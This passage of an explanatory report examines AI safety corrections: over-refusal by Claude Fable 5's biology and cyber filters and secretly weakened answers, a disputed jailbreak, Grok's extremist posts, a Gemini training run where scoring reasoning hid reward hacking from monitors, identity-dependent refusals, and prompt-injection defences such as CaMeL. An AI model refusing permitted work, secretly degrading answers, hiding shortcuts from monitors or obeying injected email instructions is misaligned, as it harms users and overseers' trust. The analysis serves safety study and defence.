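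Anthropic divides requests into four categories in its guide to the cybersecurity filters. The filters should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits or testing a network by attacking it. They let through many low-risk dual-use requests, such as searches for flaws that other models could also find, but the safety margin blocks a large fraction. They should allow benign work, such as debugging and fixing known flaws.

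The security engineer could therefore get help patching her server and might get help finding an ordinary flaw in it. She could not get an exploit to test the patch, even with her employer's permission. Anthropic says it will keep blocking this work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

The restrictions on biology were even broader. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it did this because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would use the model for dangerous research, and because it had found that the model was becoming much better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised programs at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help people design treatments or dangerous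 viruses.

Anthropic reported that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of its questions about biology and cybersecurity, which are restricted subjects. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. These figures are compatible because most people's sessions don't involve biology or cybersecurity.

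Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without switching to the weaker model. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable's restrictions on AI research, which Anthropic at first hid from users, caused a separate dispute. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model's 319-page safety document included the plan to weaken answers secretly. Anthropic expected the weakened answers to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

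Anthropic's reason for hiding the limits is relevant to false refusals generally. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch it quickly, with very few false positives. The company therefore expected secrecy to partly replace a safety margin.

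This has some logic, because an attacker who doesn't know that an attack has failed can't easily improve it. But an honest researcher who doesn't know the model has been weakened may blame a poor answer on their own idea or code. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else.

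When the company apologised and made the limits visible, it also warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the filters. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be better to drop this category of restriction altogether.

### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of the report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

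Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the bypass had unlocked. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that withdrawing a model over such a narrow finding would essentially halt all releases of leading models if the same standard applied to everyone.

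Administration officials considered the bypass far more serious. According to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A senior official said that Anthropic had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company replied that the first call contained no technical details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

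David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, also defended the order. In his account, as summarised by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the administration issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable.

Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's findings and sided with Anthropic. She said "It's not a jailbreak" and described the prompts as a way to get help that defenders need. But Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, notes that Anthropic showed her the findings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might respond to the order by keeping more models to themselves and telling the government less about weaknesses.

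Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Export rules had never before controlled access to an AI model, and it is uncertain whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The government could justify a ban on all foreign users only if the filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. He also mentioned that the order may have been partly punitive, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities and was already in a separate legal dispute with Anthropic.

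The public technical evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company. When Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, all of them could produce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that issued the order, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have little evidence to weigh against these results.

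### A new filter and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in Amazon's report, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day, nearly three weeks after its withdrawal.

The new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging as benign and doesn't intend to block it. If the company was right that the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work, the new filter made Fable less useful without preventing much harm. But the extra false refusals may have been worth accepting if the government was right.

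The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in the report. Kanwat's retrained filter did about as well against a known kind of attack but usually failed once a program could keep adjusting the attack. Anthropic has not published a comparable test of its new filter against an attacker who adapts.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update to the biology filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked a range of experts for comments and retrained the filter. Users can now get Fable's help with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

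The new version seems more accurate, not just more lenient, since Anthropic says it can detect finer differences between harmless and dual-use questions. But the company gave no figure for missed harms before and after the change, saying only that the filter would "generally" still respond to harmful and dual-use research. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from greater accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

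Fable still hands questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little from the update. Anthropic defends the original broad block by saying that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That argument is fair for programmers and most other users, who got the model sooner. But the update came two months after launch, which suggests that Anthropic could have avoided many of the early false refusals with more work and chose to do that work after the release.

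Anthropic has since used a more selective design for cybersecurity. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has a two-stage filter, like the one Cunningham and colleagues tested, and hands cybersecurity requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5 did. The two models have different abilities, though, so the drop may only reflect a smaller safety margin needed for Opus 5.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

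During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic later proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

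The draft scale has four parts:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The score is highest if the results would significantly speed up an expert's work.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
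- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A company may raise the level, for instance if it cannot fix the problem quickly, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

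Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Amazon's bypass would also rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, since weaker models could do the same things, but near the top on the government's. A shared scale would have made the need to compare Fable's results with those of other models clear to both sides, though it would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic made that comparison only after receiving Amazon's report. It also wrote the first draft of the scale just after the jailbreak had led to a government order, and the draft gives that jailbreak the lowest possible rating.

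If a jailbreak is rated against the other tools attackers could use, its rating falls as more capable models become widely available, even though an attacker can do just as much damage with it. The lower rating makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one product, because attackers would use another. But it is little help in judging whether the overall level of risk is acceptable. Companies also have little reason to fix their own weaknesses if they all measure themselves against their competitors' weaknesses.

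### Who bears the cost

False refusals are concentrated among people whose ordinary work looks dangerous, such as security testers and biologists. The average rate across all users understates how often these people are refused. A filter may make the model almost useless to a virologist but hardly affect a programmer who never mentions viruses.

In a widely reported case, The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. Hantavirus is a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. If a public health agency can't use a model during an outbreak, the harm is serious and extends to patients who have never used a chatbot.

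However, the article does not name the Claude model, so the case may have nothing to do with Fable's wide safety margin. Fortune (2026) was already reporting on the outbreak on 9 May, a month before Fable 5 was released to the public, and AJMC, a managed care journal, cites a report that the CDC was ending its response in late June. Fable 5 was available for only about three days in that period, so the researchers may well have been using an older model with narrower filters. If so, even those filters were too strict for them. The article also doesn't mention how long the block lasted or whether it delayed any work.

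A fallback is less of a loss for the user than a refusal. When a request falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the user still gets an answer from a capable model, and for a question such as what a prion is, the answer is probably just as good. Users lose the most on difficult research problems, where the stronger model's extra ability matters most, but a malicious scientist would also gain the most from that ability on these problems.

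Scientific credentials alone don't solve this. In September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A filter that allowed requests from anyone who wrote like a professional biologist would have allowed theirs too. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer vetted users fewer restrictions, so the decision depends partly on who is asking, not just on the text of the request.

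Other customers lose some privacy. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business traffic, partly to detect attacks that span many requests and partly to find and reduce false positives. It says it won't train new models on this data and that it logs every time a person looks at it.

Companies also have mixed incentives when they set a threshold. They lose customers over false refusals, but other people suffer most of the damage when a filter misses a harmful request, so a company that considered only its revenue would probably make its filters too lenient. The order against Fable 5 changed that by making a single reported bypass extremely expensive. Anthropic responded with a filter that blocks more of programmers' harmless coding requests.

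## How corrections distort what a model says

Some corrections change a model's answers instead of blocking them. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a false picture or a vaguer answer may not notice anything wrong. Google and xAI have each explained how such a correction failed in a public product, and Google has measured another during training. Researchers have also found models whose refusals, and sometimes answers, depend on who seems to be asking.

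### Google's image generator

In February 2024, Google launched a feature in its Gemini app that made pictures of people, then switched it off about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the app had apparently refused to draw white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure on the company's behalf. Earlier image generators had produced violent or sexual pictures and likenesses of real people, and Google tuned the new feature to avoid this. Google also wanted the feature to show people of more than one ethnicity when users asked for football players or someone walking a dog.

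Google had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people would be wrong. Varying ethnicity does no harm when a user asks for a football player, but a request for a Nazi soldier largely determines ethnicity, so varying it makes the picture historically false. Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan doesn't explain why the caution grew, or whether "tuned" means that Google retrained a model or added instructions to what users typed. Knowing which it was would help other companies avoid the same mistake.

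Google's immediate fix was to stop generating any pictures of people, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. In a memo reported by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff to expect better launch procedures and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail. Testing a few requests for historical figures before launch would probably have exposed the fault.

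An uncorrected generator would also have been biased. If it drew nearly every football player with the same ethnicity, it would misrepresent the world, though less noticeably. The case is good evidence that Google corrected too broadly, but weak evidence that it should not have corrected at all.

### xAI's Grok

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made its chatbot, Grok, less cautious. Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

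xAI looked for the cause with ablations, tests that remove part of a system to find out whether the problem goes away. In the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), it blamed three passages in Grok's instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

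These instructions might be harmless in a conversation about football, but in a thread full of extremists, a model that follows them will copy the extremists' tone and do less to avoid giving offence. xAI similarly said that the update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

The passages xAI blamed are not the published instruction that Czopek describes, although they push the model in the same direction. xAI said they came from "deprecated code", which usually means old code that programmers are supposed to stop using. It also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, as Wccftech reported. That is fair if it means xAI could fix the problem without retraining the model. But the model still wrote the posts, and one with firmer trained refusals might not have followed the instructions as closely. xAI ran the tests itself and had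 an obvious interest in blaming a faulty update.

The faulty code was live for 16 hours. xAI froze Grok's public account, deleted the offensive posts, removed the code and reorganised the system around it. Users could still talk to Grok privately while the account was frozen (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*; Wccftech).

A few sentences of instructions about Grok's manner changed what it said as well as how it said it, on subjects those sentences never mentioned. The case is better treated as evidence about instructions in general. It can't show that safety measures go too far, because xAI was loosening Grok's restraints.

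### Gemini 4 Argon

A correction can also teach a model to stop mentioning a fault without removing the fault. In one common kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. The model may learn to raise its score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, it may rewrite a test so that faulty code passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can check that text for signs of reward hacking. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that this can be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and outputs.

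Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the scoring program could read the model's written reasoning, so that reasoning could affect the model's score. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The run was small, and no released model came from it.

Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone judging by the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

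The 61% figure measures a fall in the vocabulary Google was counting, not in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in telltale features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, to 126 at the end. The number it admitted to would then have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start and more than one in three by the end.

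Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring program no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. It is less clear that it also caused the 26% rise, because models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on. The safest conclusion is that scoring the reasoning hid some of the behaviour without stopping it. The comparison also suggests a fix, which is to withhold the reasoning from the scoring program.

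Anthropic has accidentally exposed the reasoning of deployed models to the system that scores them in training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that a technical error did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller error of this kind in Opus 4.6.

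Redwood Research thinks a check of 100 random examples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood Research also suggests a larger-scale test, changing only the reasoning in many examples and checking whether the scores change.

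Nobody has published figures like Google's for the Anthropic models, so it is uncertain how much the errors changed what those models wrote. Redwood Research suspects that the errors were not the main problem. It guesses that Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its final answer, so penalties aimed at the answer also affect the reasoning. If that is right, hiding the reasoning from the scoring program would help less than Google's comparison suggests.

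### Refusals that depend on identity

Google's image generator refused some requests because of the people they mentioned, and researchers have looked for similar patterns in text models. Most of these studies repeat a request and change only a detail about a person, so any difference in the refusal rate must come from that detail.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that added short biographies to exam-style questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all now old models, were less accurate and declined to answer more often when the biography described someone who had little education, spoke poor English or came from outside the United States.

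Haq and Saldías tested two newer open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, on 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked in sales. In others the user gave no biography and wrote in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Singaporean. Refusals almost vanished when the user wrote in dialect and gave no biography, an effect Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

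According to the paper's own counts, most of the drop in soft refusals, where the model avoids the task without citing a rule, came from leaving out the biography, not from using the dialect. The Black biography produced 630 soft refusals, compared with 116 for African American English and 95 for standard English without a biography. Singaporean English did have an effect of its own, since it produced only 16.

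"Refusal" is also a loose term for what Gemma did. Only 38 of the 1,743 failed responses in the whole study cited a policy or said the model could not help. Many of the others asked the user for the full prompt, which is reasonable when the prompt is half a sentence. Safety training therefore probably didn't cause all of these failures, but the incomplete prompts can't explain why the Black user got more of them. Whether the model refuses or asks for the full prompt, the user has to ask again.

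The content of the answers also changed. Asked about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models gave users who said they were Black or Singaporean vague replies about "legal trouble" or misused campaign funds, but told users who wrote in dialect that he had been convicted and gone to prison. Haq and Saldías interpret this as overcorrection, in which a stated minority identity makes the model tone down anything negative.

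The average effect was tiny, however. A program rated how negatively each answer portrayed its subject, from 0 to 1, and compared this with the rating for the original Wikipedia text. Scores were 0.005 lower for a user who stated a Black identity than for the white user, and 0.008 lower for one who stated a Singaporean identity. The topic mattered far more, and answers about politics scored 0.066 lower than those about gender. The Jackson example is therefore unusually clear.

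Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, argue that researchers have overestimated the effect of identity. They told 16 open models to take on one of 15 identities, then gave them three harmless tasks in nine wordings. How often the models refused depended heavily on the task and the model. Llama2-13B refused 87% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, while Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1%. On a pure logic task, the average refusal rate across all models was 1.4%. Testing only one model on one task could therefore have suggested either a serious problem or none.

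They also found that newer models generally refused less, regardless of identity. The Gemma family was an exception. Gemma-7B rarely refused to rate offensive texts, but Gemma2-9B refused 13% of the time when the prompt included an identity and almost never otherwise. Haq and Saldías later found a gap in Gemma 3's refusals and no refusals from a newer Qwen model. On this evidence, some developers have largely solved the problem and others have not, so it doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of safety training.

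Terms for white people set off refusals too, not only the names of minorities. Averaged across models and tasks, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found refusal rates of 14.7% for a Black identity and 12.3% for a white one, compared with about 4% for a man or a person without disabilities. Any mention of race apparently made these models more likely to refuse, much as the names of religious and ethnic groups did with earlier Llama models.

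Refusing to answer for some groups more than others can distort research even if the answers a model does give are unaffected. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B was asked to complete a questionnaire on abortion stigma in the role of each of 627 imaginary people. It refused for only 8% to 10% of them overall, but for 43% of the very religious and 60% of those aged 15 to 18. It also refused for 75% of those whose race was "Other", compared with 8% of those who were white, though the "Other" group must have been small for the overall rate to be so low. Some of the refusals for teenagers were probably intended, because the reason given was that the request involved a minor. Anyone who analysed only the completed questionnaires would have had a sample missing many of the teenagers and the very religious.

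When requests are hostile, models protect some groups more than others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, turned 800 requests for demeaning text from the WildGuardMix collection into templates, filled in the names of 41 groups, and tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The models refused most often when the targets were Jewish, Muslim, Mexican or transgender people, and least often when they were Americans, French people, Taoists or men, though GPT-4o's refusal rates showed no statistically significant differences by gender. A company could defend stricter protection for groups that face more abuse, but it is harder to defend a model that writes demeaning text about other groups.

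Khorramrouz and Levy ran Gemini with its separate safety filter off, then with the filter set to block only the most clearly unsafe content. The same nationalities were among the most refused in both settings, so the pattern didn't depend on the filter and must have come largely from the model's own training.

Models that read or edit pictures also treat people unequally, but not in one consistent direction. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused 51% of questions about photographs of Asian people and 35% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rate ranged from 65% for Asian people to 49% for Middle Eastern people. The rate for questions about White people was in the middle for Phi-3.5-Vision but second-lowest for Qwen2-VL. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group. Some refusals were sensible, since the models often said they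 should not judge people by appearance, but that reason applies equally to every group.

A single test can also mislead. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked models to alter pictures of people to match identity terms. GPT refused at different rates for identities that included "gay" and those that included "straight". Gemini refused far less often and was more consistent when the same request was repeated. When a model's refusals vary from run to run, two users may be treated differently just by chance, so researchers need many repetitions to distinguish chance from bias.

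### Which guardrails distort answers

An ordinary filter only decides whether to let a text through. If it passes both the request and the reply, the user gets the same answer the model would have given without a filter. It can cause false refusals, and uneven blocking can leave gaps like those in the abortion questionnaire, but it can't turn a Viking Black or make an account of a politician's conviction vaguer. So the claim that correcting a filter distorts a model's answers is mostly wrong if "filter" has its usual meaning.

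A filter can lead to distorted answers if the company uses it to trigger something other than a block. When a filter passes a request to a weaker model, the user gets a different and perhaps worse answer. Under Fable 5's original hidden restrictions on AI research, this would have happened without anyone being told. In such cases the company has chosen to change the answer when it could have used the same filter to refuse openly.

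Instructions and training are much more likely to distort answers because they have no threshold that exempts harmless requests. The system prompt is part of the input for every request, so a sentence meant for rude posts also affects polite ones. Training adjusts weights that the model uses for many subjects, so a developer can't easily confine the change to the cases in the training examples. Trained refusal can therefore block an answer outright or distort it by making the model hedge, leave out facts or change its tone.

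A detector's effect depends on where a company uses it. If a program that detects shortcuts blocks a finished model's answer, the model doesn't change. If the company penalises the model in training whenever the program detects a shortcut, the model learns whatever lowers the penalty, and the Argon run suggests that this can include writing about shortcuts less. A company that trains a model against its own filter runs a similar risk, because the model could learn to write harmful answers that the filter doesn't recognise.

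A correction can acceptably change an answer if it affects only what it targets and the user can tell. OpenAI's safe completions, for example, leave out dangerous details on purpose. A model that leaves out only the exploit code, and says so, meets both conditions. Grok's instructions met neither, because they changed its answers on unrelated subjects and readers of its posts could not see the cause.

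Distortions are also harder to measure than blocks. Benchmarks such as XSTest mainly count refusals, so they would have counted a picture of a Black Nazi soldier as a success. To find such faults, a company has to test requests that its correction should not affect and compare the model's answers before and after the change. It also has to check the behaviour it wanted to change, not just the most visible sign of it. In the Argon run, counting words in the reasoning suggested that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, and only checking its solutions showed otherwise.

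Companies can usually undo a bad instruction faster than bad training. xAI removed Grok's faulty code within a day, whereas correcting a trained tendency may require new examples, more training and fresh tests for side effects. But instructions are also easy to add without much testing, and the faulty code did its damage in only 16 hours.

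## Limiting what an AI system knows and can do

Architectural controls limit what an AI system knows, can reach or can do, so they still work when harmful text has passed every filter and misled the model. They would help in the earlier example, where an email assistant reads a message containing hidden instructions to send its user's private files to a stranger.

### One malicious email

If a filter is the assistant's only protection, it has to recognise the message as an attack. In tests, adaptive attackers usually kept the filter's score below the threshold, and an attacker may do the same here by making the instructions look like a routine office note. If that works, the model reads the instructions, and the files are safe only if it ignores them.

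If the operator removes the assistant's permission to send anything, the hidden instructions may still fool the model, but it has no tool for sending the files. The operator also has to block the other ways data can leave. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a chatbot can leak data through a link the user clicks or an image that loads from an attacker's server. This protection makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer answer mail.

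A looser rule lets the assistant write only to approved addresses. An ordinary program checks each recipient against a list before the message goes out, so it would block a message to the stranger. But an attacker who wants something other than files could use the hidden text to make the assistant ask a colleague to ignore a security alert, and the list would allow that message.

The operator could instead require the user to confirm every message. A careful user would notice a strange recipient or an odd request to a colleague, but could miss data hidden in invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that checking a message is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant, and that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The operator can reduce the number of requests by combining the rules, for instance by asking for confirmation only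 when the recipient is not on the list.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in 1975. An AI assistant that logs in with its user's password violates it because the assistant can do anything the user can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may give access to a system without determining which actions are authorised.

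*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. The agent may order only from approved vendors, a person must approve purchases above €5,000, and its credentials work only on the systems purchasing requires. Software can check all of this before an order goes out. The company also wants the agent to rank suppliers fairly, but no program can check fairness in the same way, so Koch leaves that to audits and human review.

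Koch recommends automatic enforcement when a program can observe the relevant facts in advance, the rule is precise, and reviewing the action afterward would be too late. These conditions hold for "write only to these addresses" but not for "send nothing the user would regret."

Writing precise rules for an agent with dozens of tools is a lot of work. Progent has a language model write the rules for each task, and an ordinary program checks every action against them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on a small open model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, and it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then tried to trick the model that writes the rules into permitting the malicious action, and succeeded 2.6% of the time.

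That is encouraging, but the researchers wrote only one adaptive attack and did not use a program to improve it. They suspect that disguising the instructions also made the agent less likely to follow them. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer of its tasks under attack (27%, compared with 45% without it) and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model for each task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle.

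### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simpler rule for deciding what to take away. He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to find the data and send it out. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise his argument, the only safe remedy is to remove one of the three, because a model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data.

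The email assistant has all three. Its operator could let it read only mail from trusted senders or give it a mailbox that contains nothing private, but either change would defeat the purpose of most email assistants. Restricting what it can send is usually the practical choice.

Removing the right to send would not stop a malicious message from making the assistant delete mail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third capability to include any action that changes something. The rule allows an agent at most two of the three capabilities in one session unless a person supervises it.

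Both rules are easy to apply but coarse. An agent with no private data that can read strangers' posts and publish its own has only two of the capabilities, yet an attacker could still use it to spread spam.

### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on the current kind of language model. They propose building agents for narrower jobs, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs:

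- In an action selector, the model translates a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results.
- In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted.
- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns something too limited to carry instructions, such as yes or no. Another step combines the answers.
- In the dual-model design, a model without tools reads the untrusted text. A second model has the tools but refers to the results only by name, without seeing them.
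- In code-then-execute, the planning model writes a complete program that can call tools and isolated readers.
- In context minimisation, the system deletes the user's request before the model writes its final answer, so that tricks in the request can't affect the wording.

A fixed plan is enough to protect the files when the user asks only for a summary. The assistant reads the mail, summarises it and shows the result, and the hidden instructions can't add a step that sends anything. A fixed plan protects less if the user says, "Reply to this email with the information the sender wants." That plan includes sending a reply, and the hidden text could influence what the assistant puts in it.

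*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system also designed to deal with this problem. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. An isolated model with no tools reads the untrusted text whenever the program needs something from it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Anything made from that data gets the same restrictions. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as small Python functions.

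Suppose the hidden text causes the isolated model to copy a confidential project plan into the reply. The draft is then labelled as readable only by the project team. The sender is not on the team, so the interpreter blocks the reply. This works even if nobody recognises the message as malicious, but it requires someone to have labelled the project plan correctly and written the rule.

#### What CaMeL costs

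AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, messaging, banking and travel accounts. CaMeL completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that none of the attacks CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL processed about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended agent.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of those 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. They built 60 tasks that all do. For example, a shopping agent may have to follow a checkout page's instruction to log in first, which is harmless though it comes from an outside source. The table gives their results with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, under a fixed attack.

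| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL had a perfect security score but completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so it did no better than an agent that was switched off. The benchmark is deliberately hard for agents that follow fixed plans, and Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which a real product could do when its plan has to change. Filters had a similar problem, since PIGuard blocked many helpful instructions along with the malicious ones. DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can check and allow departures from it, kept about half of the undefended agent's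 usefulness and stopped nearly all the attacks.

More capable models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested it with five models on industrial tasks shared among several agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Ilia Shumailov, who was on the team, also helped design CaMeL.

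#### What separation leaves open

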